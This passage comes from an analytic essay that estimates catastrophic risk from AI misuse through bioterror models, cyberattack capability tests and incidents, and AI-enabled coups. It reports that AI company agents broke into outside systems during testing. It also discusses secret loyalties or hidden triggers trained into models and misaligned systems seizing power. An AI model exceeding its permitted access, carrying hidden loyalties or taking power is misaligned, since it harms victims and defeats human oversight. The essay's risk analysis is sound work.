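The simplest approach treats his range of 0.1 to 10 million as the spread of deaths across individual epidemics, which puts 5% of them above 10 million. If we also assume that this share is the same for every attacker, with or without AI, the yearly chance of a global catastrophe is

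$$0.0015 \times 0.05 = 0.000075$$

at baseline, or about 1 in 13,000. In the AI scenario it is $0.0105 \times 0.05$, or about 1 in 1,900.

The 5% is the weakest number in this calculation. In an appendix, Righetti describes the range as his estimate of average severity, and individual epidemics vary more than their average does. If deaths instead follow a power law from 10,000 to 8 billion with the same average of 2.5 million, only about 0.9% of epidemics kill more than ten million people, because most are small and a few are enormous.

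The share could also be much higher. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI coaches attackers and also helps them find a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays the same, but the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the range of deaths widens to between 100,000 and 100 million. He puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.3%. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution with that range, about 29% of epidemics would kill more than ten million people, so the yearly chance of a global catastrophe is about 1 in 260.

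This result is sensitive to how the distribution is fitted. The distribution used here has an average of 29 million deaths, while Righetti gives an average of 10 million for this scenario. If we keep the lower end of his range but match his average, about 18% of epidemics fall above the line, and the yearly chance is about 1 in 420.

The next table applies all three distributions to the baseline and to the scenario with coaching alone.

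| Deaths per epidemic | Share above 10 million | Yearly chance of 10 million deaths, baseline | Yearly chance with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, average 2.5 million | 0.9% | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lognormal, 0.1 to 10 million | 5% | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Lognormal, 0.1 to 100 million | 29% | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 330 |

AI coaching makes a catastrophe seven times as likely whichever distribution we choose, but the choice of distribution changes the probability by a factor of about thirty. The sevenfold increase also depends on the guesses about attempt rates and biologists, since helping graduates in the laboratory only triples the risk by itself.

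The answer therefore depends more on how deadly the epidemics are than on how many novices AI helps. Deadliness is also harder to estimate, because researchers can test novices in a laboratory but can't run a trial of an epidemic.

Righetti warned his reviewers that an ordinary lognormal distribution can give too much weight to enormous epidemics, so he let them cap it, and gave 10 million deaths as an example. That cap may give a better estimate of average deaths, but it would be useless for our question because it rules out any higher death toll by assumption.

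Some evidence counts against the highest row of the table. Righetti compared several estimates of epidemic severity, and most implied an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths reduced this average to 0.4 to 1.1 million. Forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic that large was far less likely than the historical record of natural epidemics implies. Righetti suggests that such a virus may be much harder to design on purpose.

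### Are novices' epidemics as deadly?

Righetti uses the same range of deaths for all three groups. Several of his reviewers disagreed, and one expected that biologists with doctorates could cause a hundred to a thousand times more harm than science graduates.

Even a tenfold difference in death tolls would change the estimates. Suppose the range for biologists' epidemics is still 100,000 to 10 million deaths, but the range for everyone else's is 10,000 to 1 million. Then only about one in 2,000 of the others' epidemics would kill more than 10 million people. The simple products from the first table would give a yearly chance of global catastrophe of about 1 in 16,500 at baseline and 1 in 8,000 with AI.

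So AI would double the risk rather than multiply it by seven, and almost all of the increase would come from biologists. A million newly capable novices would cause many more epidemics but barely raise the chance of ten million deaths. A company that tested its models only on beginners would therefore miss most of the added risk.

This conclusion could fail if AI helped novices choose as dangerous a virus as an expert would. Once a contagious disease is spreading, it doesn't matter who released it, so the gap between novices and experts might close, and novices would matter again because there are so many of them.

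### Testing a specific claim

Our invented claim about lone actors was that AI would raise the chance of such an epidemic by at least one percentage point over the decade to 2036. We can now see what it would take for this to be true.

If AI coaching were available for the whole decade and nobody added safeguards, the annual risk would rise from 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 1,900. That would add about 0.45 percentage points to the risk over the decade, and the claim would be false. With virus discovery as well, the annual risk would be 1 in 260. The increase over the decade would then be about 3.7 percentage points, and the claim would be true.

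But Righetti's yearly chances also appear to be medians. Someone who is unsure whether the chance is 0.15% or 13% should give some weight to both, so a single overall probability should be based on the average. Lognormal distributions fitted to his intervals have averages of about 0.35% at baseline and 2.6% with AI coaching. If 5% of epidemics kill more than ten million people, the yearly chances of one that large become about 1 in 5,800 and 1 in 770. AI coaching would then raise the chance over the decade by 1.1 percentage points, which is barely enough to make the claim true.

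The two answers for AI coaching differ only because one uses the middle of the estimator's uncertainty and the other uses its average. Both make the same assumptions about models, terrorists and viruses. Anyone who quotes a single probability from a simulation like this should say which of the two it is.

### Eleven reviewers

Righetti paid six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. He asked them to spend about five hours on it, estimate each number themselves, and then give an overall judgement that could differ from the model's result. They could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The table shows the medians.

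| | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance, AI coaching | Deaths a year, baseline | Deaths a year, AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The experts thought AI coaching would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, while in Righetti's simulation it rises from 89,000 to 981,000. For virus discovery, the experts' median estimate was 68,000 deaths a year, higher than his 52,000, even though they thought an epidemic less likely than he did.

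Some of these medians don't fit together. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic triples with AI coaching, but their median estimate of expected deaths rises by only 40%. This can happen because each median can come from a different expert, so the experts' row may not match any single expert's views.

The reviewers' broad agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks, because they read a draft containing his estimates before giving their own, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Even so, some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same number didn't overlap. The typical interval also widens as the calculation proceeds, from a factor of ten for the size of a group to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

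Their comments explain some of the spread. One reviewer couldn't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone actor, while another expected it to have a stronger effect than most people think. Several doubted that operational success was useful to estimate, including one who found it too intertwined with laboratory success to judge separately.

### A larger survey

In a survey published in July 2025, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters a simpler question: what is the yearly chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people? The median expert said 0.3%. Righetti, who worked on the survey, says he didn't know this result when he reached his own estimate of 0.15%.

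The survey's figure is higher partly because it includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The survey's death threshold is ten times Righetti's, but this hardly affects the comparison, because 95% of the epidemics in his range kill more than 100,000 people.

Williams and colleagues then asked how the answer would change in 13 scenarios where AI had passed some test by early 2026. If a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. In the scenario that Righetti considers closest to his AI coaching, the participants' estimates rose to about 2%.

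Most participants thought that no model would match the virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5% a year.

The 1.5% may reflect more than the test score. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s, and is asked to imagine it in 2026, may picture a world in which AI is advancing much faster than expected in every field, and give a probability for that whole world. Later forecasts also suggest this. After models had passed this test, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues still gave median probabilities of 0.3% or less for a similar outbreak in 2028. The panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the current expert view.

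The experts' median estimate was 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a written test, but 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus in the laboratory. This is strange, because the laboratory result would be much stronger evidence of danger. The difference is small and could be noise, but it suggests that the experts did not distinguish sharply between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

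The panel also disagreed on basic questions, such as whether a known virus could cause an epidemic if someone released it today. Among both experts and superforecasters, one camp gave a low probability and the other a high one. Righetti therefore gave the survey little weight when he set his 20% for this step. A median can hide such a split because it may fall between the camps, where few answers lie.

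### What safeguards would change

Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards. They told the experts to suppose that AI had enabled 50% of non-experts to make a virus, and the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% when AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

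AI had raised the risk by 0.95 percentage points from a baseline of 0.3%, and the measures removed 0.85 of those points, or almost 90% of the increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the measures also brought the risk close to the baseline when AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts.

Screening would also have reduced the risk in a world without these models, so we can't conclude that the two measures cancel the effect of AI. If screening alone would have lowered the risk from 0.3% to 0.2% (an invented figure), the 0.4% risk with AI is still twice the risk with screening and no AI.

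The package is also more demanding than it sounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI measure included keeping the most capable models proprietary, so nobody could download them. Suppliers in all the major economies would have to screen their orders. Developers still release open-weight models, so the 0.4% applies to a policy that governments have not adopted.

Righetti's model can be used to estimate roughly how much better screening would help. His estimates for the AI scenario assume no new mitigations. If better screening reduced the operational success rate of biologists from 67% to 40%, and that of graduates and everyone else from 26% to 5%, the yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from 1.1% to about 0.3%. These reductions are invented, but they show that screening could remove much of the risk even if the AI models had no safeguards. Biologists would then account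 for almost half of the remaining risk, because they can most easily justify their orders.

### Could the model be wrong?

Capable attempts are too rare to test the model against history, but we can check its attempt rates, because they apply to everyone in a group, including the many who would fail. At those rates, the three groups together would make about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or 78 in 30 years, each involving at least a month of serious effort. Righetti's database has only 13 comparable cases in about 30 years, and few of the people involved wanted to cause an epidemic. So either at least five attempts in six go unrecorded, or the rates are too high. The rate for people without science degrees, who account for two of the 2.6 attempts a year, is the most likely to be wrong. They contribute little of the risk at baseline but almost a fifth of it in the AI scenario.

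Another weakness is that the calculation treats attempts as independent, each with a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, when part of the uncertainty behind the 20% is common to all of them. If there is a 50% chance that no attempt can work, because no virus within reach would spread, and a 50% chance that each attempt works 40% of the time, the average is still 20%. Ten independent attempts at 20% would produce at least one epidemic 89% of the time, but under the shared uncertainty the figure is only 50%. However, a first success would show that it could be done, which would raise the next attempt's chance to 40%.

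The steps within one attempt are also linked. Righetti warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which multiplying many probabilities together tends to give too low an estimate. People often forget that someone who has passed a hard step is probably more skilled and determined than average, and so more likely to pass the next one. He tried to correct for this by assuming that people who succeed in the laboratory are more likely to succeed outside it. One reviewer objected that a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a secret, in which case the correction pushes the estimate too high.

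Most of the inputs are judgements rather than observations, and running a simulation 100,000 times doesn't change that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents. Biosecurity has no comparable record of attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never occurred. The paper recommends panels that include weapons specialists and people who work on biodefence, with training in giving well-calibrated probabilities. These steps would probably improve the estimates, but they can't supply the missing data.

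Writing the judgements down lets people argue about them one at a time. A reader who thinks Righetti's attempt rates are ten times too high can divide every yearly chance by ten, and one who trusts the rates but doubts the laboratory figures can change only those figures.

### Groups and states

Righetti counts only lone actors, because AI has the most room to help people who can't succeed today. That makes sense for studying AI, but it leaves out attackers who may already be more dangerous. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

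We can roughly estimate how much organised groups could add to the risk. The cases that Rose Hadshar compiled suggest that about one organisation every 22 years would pursue an epidemic if it could. Rose and colleagues (2024), whom Righetti cites, gave "somewhat capable groups" a 40% to 50% chance of succeeding at present. If we take 45%, and assume that one success in five causes an epidemic, organised groups add about 0.4% a year, more than twice the baseline for lone actors. Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failures suggest a lower chance of success. At 10%, groups would add about 0.1% a year, still more than half the lone-actor baseline.

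How much AI adds depends on which of these is closer to the truth. If groups already succeed 45% of the time and AI raises that to 60%, it adds about 0.14 points a year, a seventh of what it adds through lone actors in the coaching scenario. If they now succeed only 10% of the time, the rise to 60% adds almost half as much as AI adds through lone actors. AI may therefore help a well-funded but incompetent cult more than a competent one.

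The calculation has to treat states differently. State programmes have less need for AI guidance in the laboratory, since they can hire experts and give them years to work. AI help with virus discovery could be much more useful to them. It would add few capable attackers, but it might greatly increase the number of people a single epidemic could kill.

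## Building the case for cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger than the evidence on epidemics when it comes to what models can do and whether people would use them to attack, but weaker on how an attack would cause a catastrophe. Researchers can't rehearse an epidemic, but they can let a model attack a complete simulated network and see how far it gets. Criminals and spies also attack real networks every day, so no one has to guess whether people would try. However, a contagious disease has an obvious way to go on killing people after the attacker has finished, while it is much harder to say how a cyberattack would do $10 trillion in damage.

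### What the models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models, including open-weight ones, on a 32-step network attack that no model had finished until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also finished an attack on a simulated industrial site in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then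 exceeded that trend. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the 4.7-month estimate is less precise than it looks.

Those networks were small and had no active defenders. AISI spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the target systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably the time of its fastest run.

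The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI considers the results a lower bound, and thinks a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

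Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

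OpenAI had already classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, a month after saying it couldn't rule this out. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is fairly good evidence of the second ability, because the models were given a goal and worked out how to achieve it.

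*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, is a little more cautious. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% at evading detection, barely above its predecessor's 51%. The two evaluations may disagree less than they seem to, since "hardened" can describe anything from a carefully configured network to one with a full security team on duty.

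AISI didn't measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. A government with skilled hackers may gain mostly speed, while a beginner gains new abilities.

### Attackers and escaped agents

Attackers have used AI in real campaigns since at least 2025. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it confidently judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work and that a small number of the attempts succeeded. Claude also invented some passwords and mistook public information for secrets.

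A year later, such tools were no longer limited to governments. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models run much of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that criminals had used it since at least August, that people with minimal expertise could run it, and that some attacks gained privileged access in under three hours. One campaign stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another targeted more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. Infosecurity Magazine says the attackers accessed these customers' systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says the figure refers to attempted access, not confirmed breaches.

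Governments were among the victims that autumn. The European Commission took several applications offline after detecting what it called an AI-generated campaign, and The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* cites a report that the disruption lasted ten days. On 25 November, Canada found a breach in its export permit system, and it restored the service three days later, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) reports that another attack took some British welfare and pension services offline, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled it.

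These cases show that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks. They are weaker evidence about uplift, because nobody knows how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI. Canada's government said that many of the flaws and methods were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. The damage, such as the Commission going ten days without its payslip system, was also small by the standard of a global catastrophe.

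Another group of incidents in 2026 involved no malicious users. During tests and training, AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. Nobody at these companies intended these attacks, so the incidents belong under misalignment or poor containment. They are good evidence of capability, since the victims were real, but they provide no evidence about how many people want to cause harm and don't belong in a count of attempted misuse.

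### A model of nine attacks

To estimate how much AI adds to the damage from deliberate attacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built separate models of nine kinds of attack. Each multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times F \times P \times H.$$

$N$ is the number of attackers, $F$ is the number of attacks each attempts per year, $P$ is the chance that an attack succeeds, and $H$ is the damage from a successful attack. $P$ is the product of the chances of success at each step in the attack chain.

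Because the four numbers are multiplied together, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected loss. If AI raised the number of attackers by 20%, the number of attacks each attempts by 10%, the chance of success by half and the damage per successful attack by 10%, the expected loss would rise to almost 2.2 times its previous level.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the four numbers for a world where AI gives attackers negligible help, using past incidents, published statistics and expert review. They then estimated how AI at several levels of ability would change the numbers, defining each level by the hardest task a model could complete on a test of cyber skills. For ransomware attacks on small companies, they ran a Delphi study in which nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each number.

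Asking human experts about every attack would have taken too long, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One real expert checked the answers for implausible values. The team then combined the answers in a simulation like Righetti's, except that each run used only one expert's ranges. If an expert expects both more attackers and more damage, both estimates therefore go into the same run.

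The table shows results for the best AI models of October 2025. Attackers range from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker | Attack | Victim | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | fraud by phishing | organisations with money or data | higher |
| Level 2 | data theft and extortion | organisations with money or data | higher |
| Level 2 | stealing access to sell to others | organisations with money or data | higher |
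| Level 3 | overloading online services | organisations with money or data | higher |
| Level 3 | ransomware | a small company | higher |
| Level 3 | ransomware | a large company | lower |
| Level 4 | sabotage | a small infrastructure facility | higher |
| Level 4 | sabotage | a large infrastructure facility | higher |
| Level 5 | espionage | government, defence or communications | lower |

AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine cases, with the largest increase for phishing. The two decreases probably arose because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, not because AI makes skilled attackers worse. The experts did think that the AI of 2025 could mislead such attackers or slow them down, but a narrower range can lower the average even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline damage has a 90% chance of being $1 million and a 10% chance of being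 $20 million, which averages $2.9 million. An estimator who answers "about $1.5 million with AI" has raised the most likely value but roughly halved the average.

For the one attack that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight results may therefore be too low. They also describe AI from before any model had finished AISI's 32-step attack. Murray and colleagues estimated much higher losses for an AI that could complete every task on their two tests. But they assumed that attackers had full access to the models and that defenders didn't respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

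Neither the increases nor the decreases are much evidence about a global catastrophe. The largest physical target in the table is a single facility, and no scenario covers an attack that disables many countries at once. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, but they asked experts about the average and didn't model the rare extreme cases separately. So their method can show that AI increases the damage from cybercrime, but not how likely a single attack is to cause $10 trillion in damage.

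The results on larger targets are more relevant to scale. For ransomware, Murray and colleagues found no clear sign that AI would let gangs move from small companies to large ones. For infrastructure, AI drew relatively more attackers to large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew less there than at small ones.

### A thousand times larger

The damage from NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, is usually put at about $10 billion, though this is only a rough estimate. A cyberattack would have to do about a thousand times as much damage to reach $10 trillion.

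Adding up the losses from many attacks doesn't solve the problem. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At $500 billion a year, losses would take 20 years to reach $10 trillion, or ten years if AI doubled them. Governments should care about such enormous losses, but they would come from many crimes over a decade rather than from one catastrophe.

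If the world produces about $120 trillion a year, $10 trillion is one month's output. The table shows how long a single attack would have to stop production, ignoring repair costs and assuming that nobody makes up the lost work later.

| Share of world output stopped | Time needed to lose $10 trillion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 month |
| 25%, roughly the United States | 4 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
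| 1% | more than 8 years |

COVID-19 did more damage than this, but it reached almost every country and lasted for years. Recent technical failures have been far shorter. On 13 November 2026 a communications failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. Homeland Security Newswire's *When the Skies Stop* (2026) calls this the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reports more than 4,700 cancelled flights that day. Officials saw no sign of a cyberattack.

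Extrapolating from smaller cyberattacks to a catastrophic one with a power law requires assuming that whatever makes a company lose weeks of business could also stop a quarter of the world economy for four months, a loss of roughly $10 trillion. Under that assumption, if a $10 billion attack happened every five years (an invented rate), a $10 trillion attack would happen every 5,000 years with an exponent of 1, or about every 160 years with an exponent of 0.5.

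### What could close the gap

A single flaw could expose organisations in many countries at once. In October 2026 researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build websites. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that the flaws affected banks, airlines, telephone companies and governments, as well as Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. American officials told organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. Google also disrupted a criminal group that had used AI to find a flaw in a widely used administration tool and apparently planned to exploit it on a large scale.

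The flaws in PHP show that one discovery can expose a large part of the internet. But to cause $10 trillion in damage, an attacker would have to cost 100,000 organisations an average of $100 million each, or ten million organisations an average of $1 million each. Most would lose far less if they could restore their websites from backups within a few days.

Physical damage is harder to undo. An organisation can reinstall software, but it has to replace a ruined machine, and the manufacturer may have few to sell. The Paypers lists attacks in 2026 that affected American water treatment plants and disabled refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. It doesn't attribute them to AI, and they were local or brief enough that supplies continued. Results from AISI's simulated industrial site suggest that models are getting better at reaching such equipment, although the site had no active defenders.

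If many sites need the same scarce parts or repair crews, the damage can grow faster than the attack. Suppose an attack disables $n$ sites and crews can repair $r$ of them a day. The last site waits $n/r$ days and the average site about half as long, so the total time lost is roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{2r}$$

site-days. If crews can repair 20 sites a day, 100 disabled sites lose about 250 site-days in total, and 1,000 lose about 25,000. Ten times as many sites cause a hundred times as much disruption. On this simple model, increasing the damage a thousandfold takes only about 32 times as many sites. This is the most plausible route from a bad cyberattack to a far worse one, but it works only if governments can't find more crews or share equipment.

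Long outages can also do harm that short ones don't. Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for three days. A two-day power cut may hurt nobody, but a six-day cut would leave the hospital without power for three days. Water plants, pharmacies and food suppliers have reserves too, and when several run out together, each failure makes the others harder to fix. An attack that interfered with nuclear command could kill ten million people much faster than shortages would, but only if it started a war.

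Most people who can now do such damage have reasons not to. Ransomware gangs need victims who can still pay. States capable of sabotaging another country's infrastructure have to worry about retaliation, and a self-spreading attack could reach their own companies. Someone who wanted the whole system to collapse would have neither worry, and AI might eventually give such a person a state's abilities. A gang might also lose control of an attack it meant to limit. A full case would need an estimate of how often each of these happens, as Righetti attempted for epidemics. The number of ordinary cyberattacks can't replace that estimate, because nearly all of the attackers want money or information.

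### Do defenders limit the damage?

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that AI helps attackers but is a "more valuable friend" to defenders. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilot schemes have found and fixed more than 1,000 flaws. Of the 100,000 flaws made public worldwide in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%.

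Many organisations are slow to install fixes, and the NCSC now wants them to do it within hours. But a company that rushes out a fix may not test it properly. Several experts suspected that hurried fixes had contributed to a series of outages at banks, airlines and Microsoft in November, though this remains unproven. The companies gave separate explanations, and the American director of national intelligence saw no sign that the outages were connected. Still, a bad update to widely used software can make many systems fail at once without any attacker.

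AI companies also give defenders early access to their strongest models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets large technology companies look for flaws with Mythos, and OpenAI has a similar scheme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Early access is most useful for shared software that could otherwise fail everywhere at once, because one company's fix can protect millions of customers. But the head start may be short. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities like Astra's to arrive during 2027.

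Early access helps defenders less against attackers who don't need the best model. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose cheap Chinese models, which were good enough to break into neglected systems. Such attacks probably account for much of the everyday damage. Whether they could also cause a catastrophe depends on how many power and water companies leave important systems as poorly protected as a forgotten supplier website.

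Software diversity also gives some protection, because a single flaw reaches only the organisations that run the affected software. AI could weaken this defence by making it cheap to attack each network separately. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per success, attacks on 10,000 different networks would cost about $1.7 million, which a criminal gang could afford. That figure assumes that every network is as easy to attack as Zero Energy and that no staff intervene. It also covers only the cost of getting in, and doing lasting damage to 10,000 organisations could be much harder.

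A large campaign gives defenders many chances to notice it. If an attacker had a 52% chance of going unnoticed in each network, and the chances were independent, he would get through ten networks undetected only about once in 700 tries. The first victim to notice could then warn the others. An attacker could avoid much of this problem by striking everywhere on the same day, but he would first have to get into all those networks without anyone raising the alarm. The FBI says ARTEX is noisy enough to trigger alerts but so fast that defenders have little time to respond.

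When prevention fails, the damage depends on how well organisations recover. The NCSC advises them to keep tested backups, rehearse their response and be able to isolate damaged systems while critical services continue. They can do all of this without predicting what the next model will be able to do. In the repair example, doubling the number of sites that crews can fix each day halves the disruption, whether a beginner with an AI agent or an intelligence agency caused it.

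## Building the case for states and seizures of power

Terrorists and criminals would need new abilities to kill ten million people. Governments and large AI companies already have money, experts and equipment, and nine states have nuclear weapons. Some writers therefore think the strongest case for catastrophic misuse involves powerful users, who need less help from AI.

But powerful users also gain less from AI, because they can already do more without it. Better software adds little to the power of a state that can already kill ten million people in an afternoon with nuclear weapons. For these users, the case has to show that AI weakens a constraint that now holds them back. A would-be dictator needs soldiers who will follow his orders, a government that wants a new kind of weapon may need decades of research, and a government with nuclear weapons has to fear retaliation. Safeguards also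 offer less protection against these users, who may run the company that sets the safeguards or command the police.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin rates several groups of scenarios. "Transformative" means powerful enough to reshape society. Martin's severity ratings refer to existential catastrophe, a much higher bar than ten million deaths.

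| Scenarios | What happens | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI makes a great-power war more likely or more destructive | high | moderate |
| Totalitarianism | a group uses AI to gain lasting control over most of humanity | moderate to high | low |
| Decay | society becomes fragile, for example because cheap weapons spread | moderate to low | high |

Martin considers war the biggest threat, because new technologies have often been destructive in wars and several dangerous ones seem feasible soon. But he says his scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement". The researchers whose 2019 survey answers prompted his study were also unsure, with a median confidence of 2 out of 7. The scores are a reasonable guide to what deserves research, but they aren't probabilities.

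### Coups without human soldiers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group could seize power without persuading those people to help.

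A president or general could seize power openly by replacing staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Human soldiers may refuse an order they think is illegal, but an AI system would do so only if its training led it to.

Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its AI systems. The company might sell military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. If AI systems helped train their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

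A few people could also keep the best AI systems for themselves. If those systems were better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, these people could use them to build up power until nobody could stop them.

Suppose a plotter needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, he has about a 1% chance of getting all 20. If AI replaces 15 of them, he needs only the other five, and his chance rises to about 33%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because commanders watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, which raises his chance above 1% even without AI.

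People try to seize power far more often than they try to start epidemics. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. So the motive is common, but most attempts took place in poorer countries with weak institutions. The worldwide rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in the United States and China, which have the most capable AI.

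The evidence that AI could help a plotter is uneven. It is strongest for hacking, because OpenAI's models have taken control of the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Developers can already train a hidden trigger into a model, but a secret loyalty would have to survive years of testing, and the model would have to identify the right moment to act. Even a plotter with perfectly loyal software would need people or machines to occupy the parliament, and no army has come close to replacing its soldiers with machines.

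Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. These measures work only if the people in charge can't remove them, and a president who controls both the army and its AI supplier might be able to.

A commenter on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* raised a further danger. Someone attempting such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to keep them in check. If the systems are misaligned, they could take power for themselves. This risk might make a sensible plotter hesitate.

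### How a coup becomes a global catastrophe

A coup can succeed without killing anybody, so for the death toll to reach ten million, the new rulers have to cause those deaths at home or start a war abroad.

A government can cause a global catastrophe inside its own borders without AI, but only if it rules a large country. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians in less than four years, about a fifth of the population or more. They couldn't have killed ten million people at home, because Cambodia had only about eight million. In China, government policy led to a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed at least 15 million people by most estimates.

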